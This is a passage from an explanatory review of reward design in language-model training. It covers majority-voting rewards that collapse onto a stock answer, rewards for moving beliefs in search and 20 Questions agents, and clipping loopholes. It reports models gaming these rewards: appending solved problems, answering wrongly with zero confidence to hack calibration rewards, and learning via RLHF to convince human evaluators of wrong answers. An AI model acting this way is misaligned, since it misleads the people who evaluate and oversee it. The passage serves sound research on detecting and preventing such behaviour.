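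Both responses earned the full reward because every sampled response gave 0 as its final answer. The reward compared only the final answers, so the model could keep its correct working and still earn the full reward with an unrelated answer.

Shafayat and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in their mathematics model, which came to write nearly random text followed by the same answer to almost any question. They point out that this is an optimal policy for the voting reward. A model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly, much as an agent that stays in a dark room is never surprised.

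### How a majority becomes unanimous

Some wrong answers need no such trick. He and colleagues prove that majority voting strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often, whether or not it is right. Let $\pi_k(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ before a round of training. The new model $\pi$ should maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}.$$

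The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for changing the model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. At the maximum, a small increase in any one probability $\pi(y)$ must bring no gain beyond a constant $c$, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

$$r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}-\beta=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is whatever number makes the total 1. With a voting reward, $r(y)$ is 1 for responses that give the majority answer and 0 for all others. The update therefore multiplies the first group by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others alone before dividing everything by $Z$. If the majority answer had a share $p$, its new share is

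$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by the same factor. Suppose that answer starts with a share of 0.4 and $\beta=1$.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the leading answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

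Accuracy rises from 40% to 99% if the leading answer is correct, but if the correct answer started in second place with 35%, its share falls below 1%. The reward follows the same path in both cases. Near the end, each round multiplies the share left to the other answers by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37. He and colleagues call this geometric convergence.

The theorem assumes that the same answer stays in the lead, that every round makes some progress, and that the penalty applies to changes from the previous round's model. If the penalty applied to changes from the original model instead, the share would stop at 64% when $\beta=1$. This would rarely help in practice, because designers use much weaker penalties. With $\beta=0.001$, the value Shafayat and colleagues used, the odds could still grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$.

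Actual training takes small steps toward this optimum, and the experiments follow the predicted pattern. He et al. trained a model on one problem at a time, drawing 1,024 responses at each step to make the vote reliable. On one problem, the leading answer's share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% in ten steps and to 99.8% in fifty, and the same answer led throughout.

In another test, they trained on 25 separate problems using the average log probability as the reward. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial answer.

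How soon voting fails may therefore indicate how good the original preferences were. He and colleagues found that, of seven models, those that lasted longer under voting also gained more from training on true answers. They suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of a model before compute-intensive training, and they say the test needs no answer key. But they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the voting reward falls below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires the true answers.

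### Amplified preferences and learned tricks

Sharpening alone cannot explain the answer 0. If 68.4 grams was the most common answer to the sucrose question at first, sharpening would have made it unanimous. Training instead moved the model to an answer unrelated to the question.

Either of these failures can cause the same drop in accuracy, so they need different names. In *amplification*, the model becomes more certain of an answer it already preferred on that problem. In *gaming*, a response becomes more common because it scores well, even on problems where the model didn't already prefer it. Appending a solved problem and padding with repetition are both gaming.

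The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because the update formula can only reweight responses that already had some probability, so the model must have had at least a tiny chance of writing 0 from the start. A developer can still check by sampling the model from before this training. If the wrong answer was already the most common one, training probably amplified it. If it was rare then and now appears everywhere, the reward has selected it. It is further evidence of gaming if the model's working leads to a different answer from the one it gives, as in the sucrose example.

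Most accuracy curves don't come with this check, so they can't show how much of a decline each process caused. The slow decline under majority voting, for instance, could begin with the model reinforcing its own mistakes and end with it giving a stock answer.

### Why many problems collapse onto one answer

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it predicts a different confident answer for each one. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) offers an explanation of why the problems end up with the same answer, and why this happens only when there are many problems.

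Suppose a problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the model answers plus with probability $p$. Let $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of plus. The model answers three times, and training reinforces the answers that match the majority. A reinforced plus raises $z$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and a reinforced minus lowers it by an amount proportional to $p$.

When the vote splits two to one, the average effect is zero. Two pluses and a minus occur with probability $3p^2(1-p)$ and push $z$ up by $\tfrac23(1-p)$. The opposite split occurs with probability $3p(1-p)^2$ and pushes $z$ down by $\tfrac23p$. Both products equal $2p^2(1-p)^2$, so they cancel. Only unanimous votes are left, and their average effect is

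$$F=p^3(1-p)-(1-p)^3p=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This drift is zero at $p=0.5$, positive above that and negative below it. At $p=0.6$ it is 0.048 and at $p=0.4$ it is −0.048, so on each problem the model shifts toward the answer that is already more likely.

Now take $N$ problems, half of them starting at 60% plus and half at 40%. They share a parameter $v$:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ moves every problem in the same direction, with a strength set by the coupling $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a formatting habit or a general preference for some number, such as 0.

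At first the two groups pull $v$ in opposite directions with equal force. But each update uses a random sample of answers, so $v$ will soon move a little. If it moves the groups to 61% and 41%, their drifts become +0.052 and −0.044. The upward pull is now stronger, so $v$ moves further up, which widens the difference in strength between the two pulls.

This happens only while the problems are undecided. If the groups stood at 90% and 10%, a shift to 91% and 11% would give drifts of +0.067 and −0.076, and $v$ would move back. The behavior changes at about 79% (or 21% for problems that favor minus), where the magnitude of the drift peaks at $F^*=0.096$.

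The outcome of training therefore depends on how much the common push grows before each problem reaches 79%, where it starts to resist that push. With more problems, training visits each one less often, so each $u_i$ moves at a speed proportional to $1/N$. Every visit moves $v$, however, so the common push grows at a speed that doesn't depend on $N$. Having more problems therefore gives the common push more time to grow before they reach 79%.

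Writing $w$ for the common shift in log-odds and $\eta$ for the step size, the two speeds are

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\eta\lambda^2F'(z)\,w.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $d\ln w/dz=\lambda^2N\,F'/F$. Adding this up from the starting point to 79% gives the total growth of the shift, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^*}{F_{\text{start}}}.$$

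In Ding's simulations, the problems collapsed onto one answer when $\Lambda$ exceeded about 2.6. With a coupling of 0.3 and a starting majority of 60%, the critical number of problems is

$$N_c=\frac{2.6}{0.3^2\times\ln(0.096/0.048)}\approx 42.$$

A starting majority of 70% raises the critical number to about 213, and above 79% the theory predicts no collapse. Halving the coupling roughly quadruples the critical number. The simulations covered couplings from 0.035 to 0.28, so the example is just outside their range. The fitted threshold varied between 2.1 and 3.6 across sets of runs.

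In simulations that collapsed, the voting reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to chance (50%). Sampling noise creates a slight preference for one answer, and the reward amplifies it until it overrides the answers favored on individual problems. This happens without the model discovering a strategy.

Ding also trained a small neural network to predict whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version computed its answer in a way that canceled any shift common to all inputs, and it never collapsed. When Ding added an adjustable common shift to that version, it did collapse, and more often as the shift grew stronger. This is good evidence that the common shift caused collapse in that network.

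The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would fail. A simulation based on each untrained network correctly predicted the more likely outcome in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. It ranked the networks by risk fairly well, but one network that the theory rated as having no risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The prediction assumes that how strongly the problems affect one another stays fixed, but training changes this. Ding hasn't tested the theory on pretrained language models.

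### When wrong votes do little harm

He and colleagues had already found that stability depends on the number of training problems. They trained the same model for 600 steps on collections of different sizes. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The result held in all three repeats with 32 problems and all three with 512.

Ding developed his theory to explain this result. He and colleagues had earlier proposed another explanation, that a model can memorize a few problems through small local changes without altering its general behavior. In support, they found that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its original distribution as training on 32 did. Both explanations could be true, and no experiment has yet distinguished between them in a language model.

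Training on small collections is stable, so voting is useful for a model that is about to face a particular set of questions. He et al. trained a model on 40 competition problems without their answers, then tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose and stayed up, and it also rose on a different competition.

More surprisingly, training improved accuracy even when the votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model unanimous in those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other competition problems improved. In a smaller test, they trained on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-scoring response was mostly wrong. The model then correctly answered two problems outside the training set that it had previously gotten wrong.

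*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how this can happen. Each training step adds up the parameter changes from many problems. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem, and it does damage only if many wrong votes change the parameters in the same direction.

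If every contribution has length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is $\rho$, the sum of $B$ contributions has length

$$\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}.$$

Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between true-answer contributions on problems the model usually got right. For a batch of 256 such problems, the formula gives a total length of 41. If 77 of the problems (30%) instead contributed errors of length 1 in unrelated directions, the sum of those errors would have a length of only about $\sqrt{77}\approx 9$.

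The measured errors of majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as those of a random reward. On five models, the average update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the precision of the measurement. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the voting update was still expected to improve the model on 82% of them, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

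Another experiment compared random errors with the same number of systematic errors. Reversing a random 20% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact. Reversing 20% by a single rule, which penalized the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, reduced the cosine similarity between the resulting update and the true-answer update to 0.29. When the rule reversed about 30% of the labels, the cosine was negative, so training would have moved the model away from correct answers.

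Self-certainty has some of this common error because it favors confident-sounding text on every problem. Its cosine was 0.90 in the same comparison. With an adjustment for response length, the cosine was 0.94 or higher on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. That may help explain why majority voting sometimes works where self-certainty fails.

The two kinds of reward produced matching updates but different results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-response vote on MATH500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with rewards based on voting and to 84.5% with rewards based on true answers. The runs were short and used only one model, so they don't conflict with a collapse after several hundred steps.

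The errors were also slightly correlated over time. Across nine consecutive steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and the errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. In Ding's theory, collapse starts from a small, persistent common error like this one, but nobody has followed such an error from these first steps to a collapse.

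### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version that scores best, which preserves the early gains. The reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

Co-rewarding makes agreement harder to achieve. As He and colleagues describe it, the model answers both the original question and a rephrased version, and a response earns reward for matching the majority on each. An answer that depends on accidental wording therefore earns less. But the model still earns the full reward if it makes the same mistake on both versions, or if it answers 0 to everything.

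Ding's remedy for the stock answer is a bonus for variety in the answers across a batch. The model can still be certain about each problem, but it is penalized for giving the same answer to all of them. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the neural network, it kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network split the inputs into two equal groups according to a pattern unrelated to the task and was confident about both, which satisfied the certainty reward and the variety bonus without solving the task.

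Other remedies improve the model's preferences before the reward amplifies them. Rahman and colleagues took a Llama model that gained nothing from majority voting and trained it first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Voting then produced substantial gains, but it brought little improvement when the second stage used the same problems with only their final solutions. These results fit the amplification account, but the preparation again requires verified solutions, which the reward was supposed to avoid.

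He and colleagues think rewards based on checking have better long-term prospects than rewards based on confidence. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model proposed solutions and judged them itself. Around step 200, its judgements became less accurate as it began to exploit them, but they later recovered, and true performance kept rising. The checker was still fallible. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with one wording of the checking instructions but failed with another, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

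## Training experiments: language models rewarded for moving a belief toward a known answer

Developers who have an answer key can reward a model for moving its belief toward the right answer rather than for being confident. This is useful when the model must ask questions or search for documents before answering, because a reward for the final answer alone gives every step of a failed attempt the same score, including steps that uncovered something useful.

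Let $b_t$ be the probability that an estimator gives to the correct answer after step $t$. The usual reward for the step is

$$r_t=\ln b_t-\ln b_{t-1}.$$

A search that raises the probability of the known answer from 0.1 to 0.4 earns $\ln 4=1.39$ nats, and one that makes the estimator confident of a wrong answer loses reward. Scoring against a known answer therefore prevents the failure seen with majority voting, where training strengthened whichever answer the model already preferred. The designer still has to choose an estimator and a way to add up the changes, and the known answer doesn't show whether the evidence justified a change.

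### Twenty Questions

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reward on the game of 20 Questions. One language model tries to identify a secret word by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, which a larger model answers. After each answer, the researchers add a short prompt beginning "Is the secret" and measure the probability that the questioning model gives to the secret word as the continuation, so the policy itself is the estimator.

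ΔBelief-RL gives each turn a reward that combines the result of the game, $\lambda$ times the rise in log belief in the known answer, and penalties for extra turns, repeated questions and bad formatting. If the belief falls, the belief reward is zero instead of negative.

Before training, they checked that the measure tracks progress. At each turn they sampled eight questions, obtained the answers and kept the question that most raised the belief in the secret word. This improved success at every model size they tried. A player couldn't use this method in a real game, because it requires knowing the secret word.

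They then trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 1,000 words and tested them on 433 others.

| Training | Success, 1.7B | Success, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Examples, then outcome reward | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Examples, then outcome and belief rewards | 24.8% | 33.7% |

The paper's appendix gives the last figure as 35.7% instead of 33.7%, which doesn't change the comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 670 billion parameters and no special training for the game, reached 14.4%.

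The gains carried over to other tasks. The 4B model's success rate was higher than with outcome-only training by 28.5 percentage points on murder mysteries, 12.6 at guessing a city and 11.1 on customer service problems. When the researchers allowed 50 questions instead of 20, its lead in the original game grew to 26 points. None of these tests included a belief reward, so the model must have learned something useful about asking questions.

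Training went best when the belief reward had a weight of $\lambda=0.1$ and collapsed at 0.5 or above. Belief changes in a single turn ranged from about −22 to +24 nats, while winning earned 2 points. The largest rise was therefore worth about 2.4 points at $\lambda=0.1$, more than winning the game, and about 12 points at 0.5. The collapse could have come from unstable updates as easily as from gaming, since both become more likely when the belief reward is much larger than the outcome reward.

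### What clipping does

If falls in belief count against the agent, the changes over a whole game cancel except for the first and last beliefs:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ln b_t-\ln b_{t-1}\right)=\ln b_T-\ln b_0.$$

Suppose the belief goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1 and up to 0.4 again. The rewards are 1.39, −1.39 and 1.39, so the agent earns 1.39 nats, the same as for a single rise. If the reward is clipped at zero, the fall costs nothing and the agent earns 2.77. In general,

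$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(\ln b_t-\ln b_{t-1},\,0)=\ln b_T-\ln b_0+\text{(total of all falls)}.$$

An agent can therefore raise its clipped reward by losing ground and regaining it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same danger for a robot, which may circle one checkpoint forever if it is rewarded for reaching landmarks. The standard protection is potential-based shaping, which rewards a move from state $s$ to $s'$ with $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ measures closeness to the goal and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The unclipped belief reward has this form, with $\Phi=\ln b$ and $\gamma=1$.

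Clipping also rewards noise, even if the agent never tries to exploit it. If the starting belief is 0.5 and the correct answer is "yes", a positive result on the 80% test raises the belief to 0.8 and earns 0.47 nats, while a negative one lowers it to 0.2 and loses 0.92. The table gives the average reward for this test and for the broken version, whose results are coin flips that the estimator still treats as 80% accurate.

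| Test | Unclipped reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Working, right 80% of the time | +0.19 nats | +0.38 nats |
| Broken, right 50% of the time | −0.22 nats | +0.24 nats |

Without clipping, the reward for the working test equals its information gain of 0.28 bits, and the broken test loses reward on average because the answer key reveals the estimator's mistake. Information gain computed from the estimator's own beliefs could not reveal that mistake, and clipping the reward removes the protection that the answer key provides.

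Auzina and colleagues clipped the reward because training went worse with the alternatives. Without clipping, large negative values could overwhelm the reward for winning and destabilize learning.

Their penalties only partly remove the incentive to move the belief back and forth. Each turn deducts 0.05 points, so a drop from 0.4 to 0.1 and back incurs 0.10 in penalties over two turns. At $\lambda=0.1$ the recovery adds 0.14, for a net gain of 0.04, and larger swings would gain more. However, repeating a question deducts a full point, and the game ends after 20 turns.

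The way they assign credit is probably a stronger safeguard. Training compares each turn with the same turn in other attempts at the same word, and credits it only for its own belief change and the final result. A question that lowers the belief gets no credit for the later recovery, so training is unlikely to reinforce lowering the belief just to raise it again. The number of questions and the share of repeats both fell faster than under outcome-only training, whereas an agent exploiting the reward would probably prolong the game.

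The same issue arises when a reward tracks task progress instead of a belief. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents credit for each task requirement they meet, such as choosing the right type of product in an online shop, and subtracts credit when they undo their progress. If the size of these credits and deductions isn't limited, they add up to the agent's final progress, so losing progress and regaining it earns nothing extra.

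However, Chen and colleagues cap the reward or penalty for each step at 0.3 in most of their experiments, which reopens a smaller loophole. An agent that loses 0.6 of its progress in one step is penalized only 0.3, then earns 0.6 by regaining that progress in two steps of 0.3. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that their reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Choosing the estimator

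Using the policy as the estimator means the designer doesn't need a second model. IGPO, a method for training search agents, also rewards each search for how much it raises the policy's own probability of the correct answer. In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that successful searches accumulated much more of this gain than failed ones during IGPO training. They used this finding to build IGRPO, which uses the belief mainly to choose which partial searches to continue.

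In IGRPO, the chance of continuing a branch is proportional to $e^{\gamma v}$, where $v$ is the average of the policy's current probability for the correct answer and the latest rise in that probability, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favors branches with a higher $v$. If $\gamma=5$, a branch with $v=0.6$ is about seven times as likely to continue as one with $v=0.2$. Completed searches earn reward only for a correct answer, so an inflated belief can waste computation but can't earn reward for a wrong answer. Branches that stop before reaching an answer are an exception, since their reward comes from the accumulated gain. IGRPO's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 2.9 percentage points higher than the best competing method's with 3B models and 1.8 points higher with 7B models.

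When the policy is also the estimator, its wording can affect the score. Language models tend to repeat words already in their context, and the model trained by Auzina and colleagues often lists candidates in its questions, such as several kinds of fruit. Mentioning a word could raise its probability before the answer provides any evidence. Because the model also succeeded on other tasks, this effect is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, but it could still distort the reward for individual questions.

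*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) instead computes the reward with a frozen reference model, so that the reward for the same evidence stays the same as the policy changes. The agent answers questions by choosing which documents to read from a fixed collection, and the reward for each document is the resulting increase in the reference model's log probability of the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues had found that a policy could exploit a frozen estimator by appending a solved problem to its answer. Dou's agent has less opportunity to do this, because the reward formula includes only the question and the documents, not the agent's own reasoning.

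CIGPO was much more stable than outcome-only training in a test with a 3B model. Outcome-only training reached an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) of 0.430 after 50 steps, but by step 150 every response broke the required format. Training compared two attempts at each question and reinforced the better one, so it had no better attempt to reinforce once both received the same penalty. CIGPO avoided this problem and reached 0.518.

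If this explanation is right, any reward that differed between the two attempts might have helped, so the result doesn't show that the reward worked by measuring information. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer also accumulated 2.10 nats of gain on average, compared with 4.06 for correct ones. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200, even though F1 kept rising.

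*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* assumes in its theory that the model is a Bayesian reasoner whose interpretation of a document doesn't depend on its earlier beliefs. Under that assumption, the falls in entropy from successive searches add up to the total fall. But rewarding a fall in entropy can also reward a model for becoming confident in a wrong answer, so the training reward uses the answer key instead. The policy answers a question 12 times with the retrieved document and 12 times without it. Another model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the reward is how much the document raises the log probability of the correct group.

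The method averages this reward over all searches in an attempt, so extra searches don't automatically add to the total. As in 20 Questions, a moderate weight worked best. Average accuracy for a 3B model was 29.9% without the belief reward, 34.6% at a weight of 0.6 and 32.0% at a weight of 1.

A search can be essential and still earn little reward if its value depends on what a later search finds. In one example from the paper, the question is where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. One document identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and another gives their origin as Bolton. The measured gain from both documents together was larger than the sum of their separate gains.

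### A simulator that knows what the evidence supports

In some training environments, a simulator can compute the correct belief exactly. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. An agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. If the agent guesses cup 4 and happens to be right, grading against an answer key gives it the same reward as an agent that looked. The simulator can rule out every arrangement that conflicts with what the agent has seen and calculate that the guess has only a 50% chance of being right.

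The method uses this exact belief to look ahead and assign higher probabilities to better actions. The agent's reward is the log of the probability of the action it takes. Lifting another cup gives a reward of about 0, while guessing gives about −7.4, even if the guess is correct.

Across three models and three sets of visual tasks, this training raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Training that rewarded only the outcome, with a similar learning method, lowered it by 1.0 point. A third version, in which a judge model with access to the hidden answer scored the agent's stated beliefs, raised accuracy by 7.9 points. Such a judge can reward a true claim even when the agent had no evidence for it.

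Almost all the improvement came from waiting longer before answering. Training reduced the share of premature answers from 76–87%, depending on the model, to 44–46%, but it did not make the agents' individual steps more informative. Accuracy on new games of the kinds used in training rose by 18.1 points. Answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, but the trained agents were less accurate than the originals when both had the same amount of evidence, which subtracted 8.5 points.

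The agents also wrote down which answers they still considered possible, but the main version of the reward did not depend on these statements. Sin and colleagues tested adding a reward for the statements' accuracy. For one 4B model, the extra reward left accuracy on the training games about the same and lowered accuracy on a set of simulated kitchen tasks from 55.5% to 45.8%.

With the extra reward, the model's statements in the training games matched the evidence on 57% of turns instead of 39%. But the model also came to rely on these statements too much, which made the remaining errors more harmful. When it wrote that only one answer was possible although the evidence still allowed several, it answered immediately 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the extra reward.

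### Poor questions and poor belief tracking

In one example game from Auzina and colleagues, the secret word was "honeycrisp". The trained 4B model asked a useful question and established that the fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange. It then asked about bananas, grapes and pineapples, which the answer had already ruled out.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, argue that weakness in either asking questions or updating beliefs holds back the other skill. If a model ignores the reply to a good question, the question doesn't improve its final answer, so an outcome reward doesn't encourage such questions. If the model asks poor questions, the replies give it little practice in updating its beliefs. The researchers call this trap information self-locking.

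To test the first part of the argument, they kept a model's questions fixed and used a better method to update beliefs from the replies. The number of informative questions was then much more strongly related to the final reward. The model had been asking some useful questions, but the reward had not reflected their value because the model updated its beliefs poorly.

They also replaced every reply in a medical interviewing task with "Unknown". This lowered accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before outcome-only training and from 61% to 55.5% after it. The trained model was more accurate overall, but it depended less on what the patient said and was more likely to stick with its initial diagnosis. Scores can therefore rise while the skill the task is meant to teach declines.

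Zou and colleagues express the trap mathematically. Let $I$ measure how informative the model's questions are and $C$ how well it absorbs the replies. When both are low, one training update can increase them by at most about

$$\Delta I\le \eta\,\alpha\,C,\qquad \Delta C\le \eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the other constants are positive. If $C=0.01$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\alpha=1$, an update can improve question quality by no more than 0.0001. The result depends on several assumptions about how rewards and beliefs are related, and it predicts slow progress rather than a permanent trap.

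A belief reward can credit a useful question even if the final answer is wrong, but only if the reply changes the estimator's belief. When the policy is its own estimator and fails to use the evidence in the reply, the question gets no reward. The smaller model in the 20 Questions experiment may illustrate this limit. It succeeded more often after training, but its belief in the correct word rose during a game much as it had before training. A separate, more capable estimator could credit useful questions that the policy's own estimates would miss.

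Zou and colleagues' remedy, AReW, labels each question as informative or uninformative and each belief update as moving toward or away from the correct answer. Within each attempt, it then shifts credit from the bad steps to the good ones. These adjustments sum to zero, so an agent can't increase its total credit by moving back and forth. AReW improved results in 27 of 28 comparisons. In one task, where a model infers a user's preferences by asking them to compare items, the score rose from 18.3 to 80.3.

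The labels don't have to be perfect, although one result is hard to explain. When the researchers reversed each label with a probability of 50%, which removed all information from the labels, the score on the preference task was still 30.3. According to the theory, such labels should give no benefit, so some of the improvement may come from variation between runs or from the changed updates themselves.

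### Answering wrongly to look calibrated

Designers can also use an answer key to train a model to state its confidence honestly. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, then receives $f(c)$ if the answer is correct and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. A common choice is the Brier score, with $f(c)=-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c)=-c^2$. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% confidence, its expected reward is −0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, it earns 0, the maximum reward.

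Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking*. When they trained a 3B model with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. A reward based on the logarithm of the stated confidence had the same effect. In some cases, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

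Adding a point for each correct answer helps only if the confidence term isn't too strong. Suppose $f(c)=1-k(1-c)^2$ and $g(c)=-kc^2$. A model that is right with probability $p$ and says so earns, on average,

$$p\left[1-k(1-p)^2\right]-(1-p)kp^2=p\left[1-k(1-p)\right].$$

With $k=1$ this is $p^2$, so a better chance of being right always increases the reward. With $k=2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. If the model would get a question right 30% of the time, an honest attempt then earns −0.12, while a deliberate failure earns 0.

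Tan and colleagues identify the conditions that prevent this. Honesty must be the best policy, so for every $p$ the expected reward $pf(c)+(1-p)g(c)$ must be highest at $c=p$. At that point a small change in $c$ makes no difference, which gives

$$pf'(p)+(1-p)g'(p)=0.$$

Making an effort must also pay. Let $E(p)=pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$ be the reward for an honest model that is right with probability $p$. Its rate of change is

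$$E'(p)=f(p)-g(p)+\underbrace{pf'(p)+(1-p)g'(p)}_{0}=f(p)-g(p).$$

A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the reward, as long as a correct answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Stating more confidence must also never lower the reward for a correct answer or raise it for a wrong one. The gap between $f$ and $g$ then can't shrink as confidence rises, so the designer needs to check it only near zero confidence. With $k=1$ both rewards are 0 there, which is acceptable. With $k=2$ a correct answer loses 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing, so the reward can be hacked.

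The training results largely matched this prediction. One dataset contained questions about a set of sources from which the researchers had randomly removed two. The table shows the 3B model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier, $k=1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

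With $k=2$, accuracy fell most sharply, in relative terms, on the hard questions, where failing deliberately earns more reward than an honest attempt. The same reward hardly affected accuracy on one collection of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. The conditions identify which rewards create an incentive to fail deliberately, but not in which training runs models will learn to do so. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee good learning, since training with one reward that met them produced only 33% accuracy on the easy problems of the second mathematics collection, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded.

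### Tasks without an answer key

Many tasks people want help with have several good answers or no known one. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding belief in a single reference answer could discourage other valid solutions. An exact belief is even harder to obtain than a reference answer, because the simulator Sin and colleagues use must be able to list every possible hidden state.

A developer can train a model on tasks that have an answer key and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that don't. Results on the simulated kitchen tasks are encouraging, since accuracy rose by 14 to 33 percentage points even though the models had not trained on those tasks and there was no exact belief to compute. But success on those tasks is easy to check, so they can't show whether the skill would carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

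The alternative is to reward an effect of the evidence that can be measured without knowing the answer. *InfoPO* (2026) considers a reward for how much a user's reply changes the model's probabilities for its next action. A customer service agent could try to exploit this reward by asking "Could you tell me more?" A long reply might change those probabilities considerably without supplying the order number the agent needs. To check for this, the researchers compare vague questions with ones that ask for a specific missing detail, with replies matched for length. If the reward were based on a known answer, the long reply would earn it only by making that answer more likely.

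## Evidence from human evaluators, model judges and deployed systems

When a task has no answer key, developers often ask people to judge a model's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually train a reward model to imitate those judgements, then train the policy to score well on it. A policy can earn approval by changing what evaluators believe without improving the answer, as the formal model of evaluators with a partial view predicts.

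Training on evaluators' approval resembles a reward for information or certainty but is not equivalent to one, because an evaluator who is sure that an answer is wrong gives no approval, while a certainty reward would be at its maximum. To show how this training affects evaluators, a study has to measure both how far their beliefs moved and how often those beliefs were right.

### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

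Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both with real people. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained one version against a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' responses. They rewarded a separate model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

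The researchers then hired 35 people to check the answers, giving them the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students checked the programs, with ten minutes for each. On 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. The table includes the share of wrong outputs they accepted on questions that both versions got wrong.

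| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

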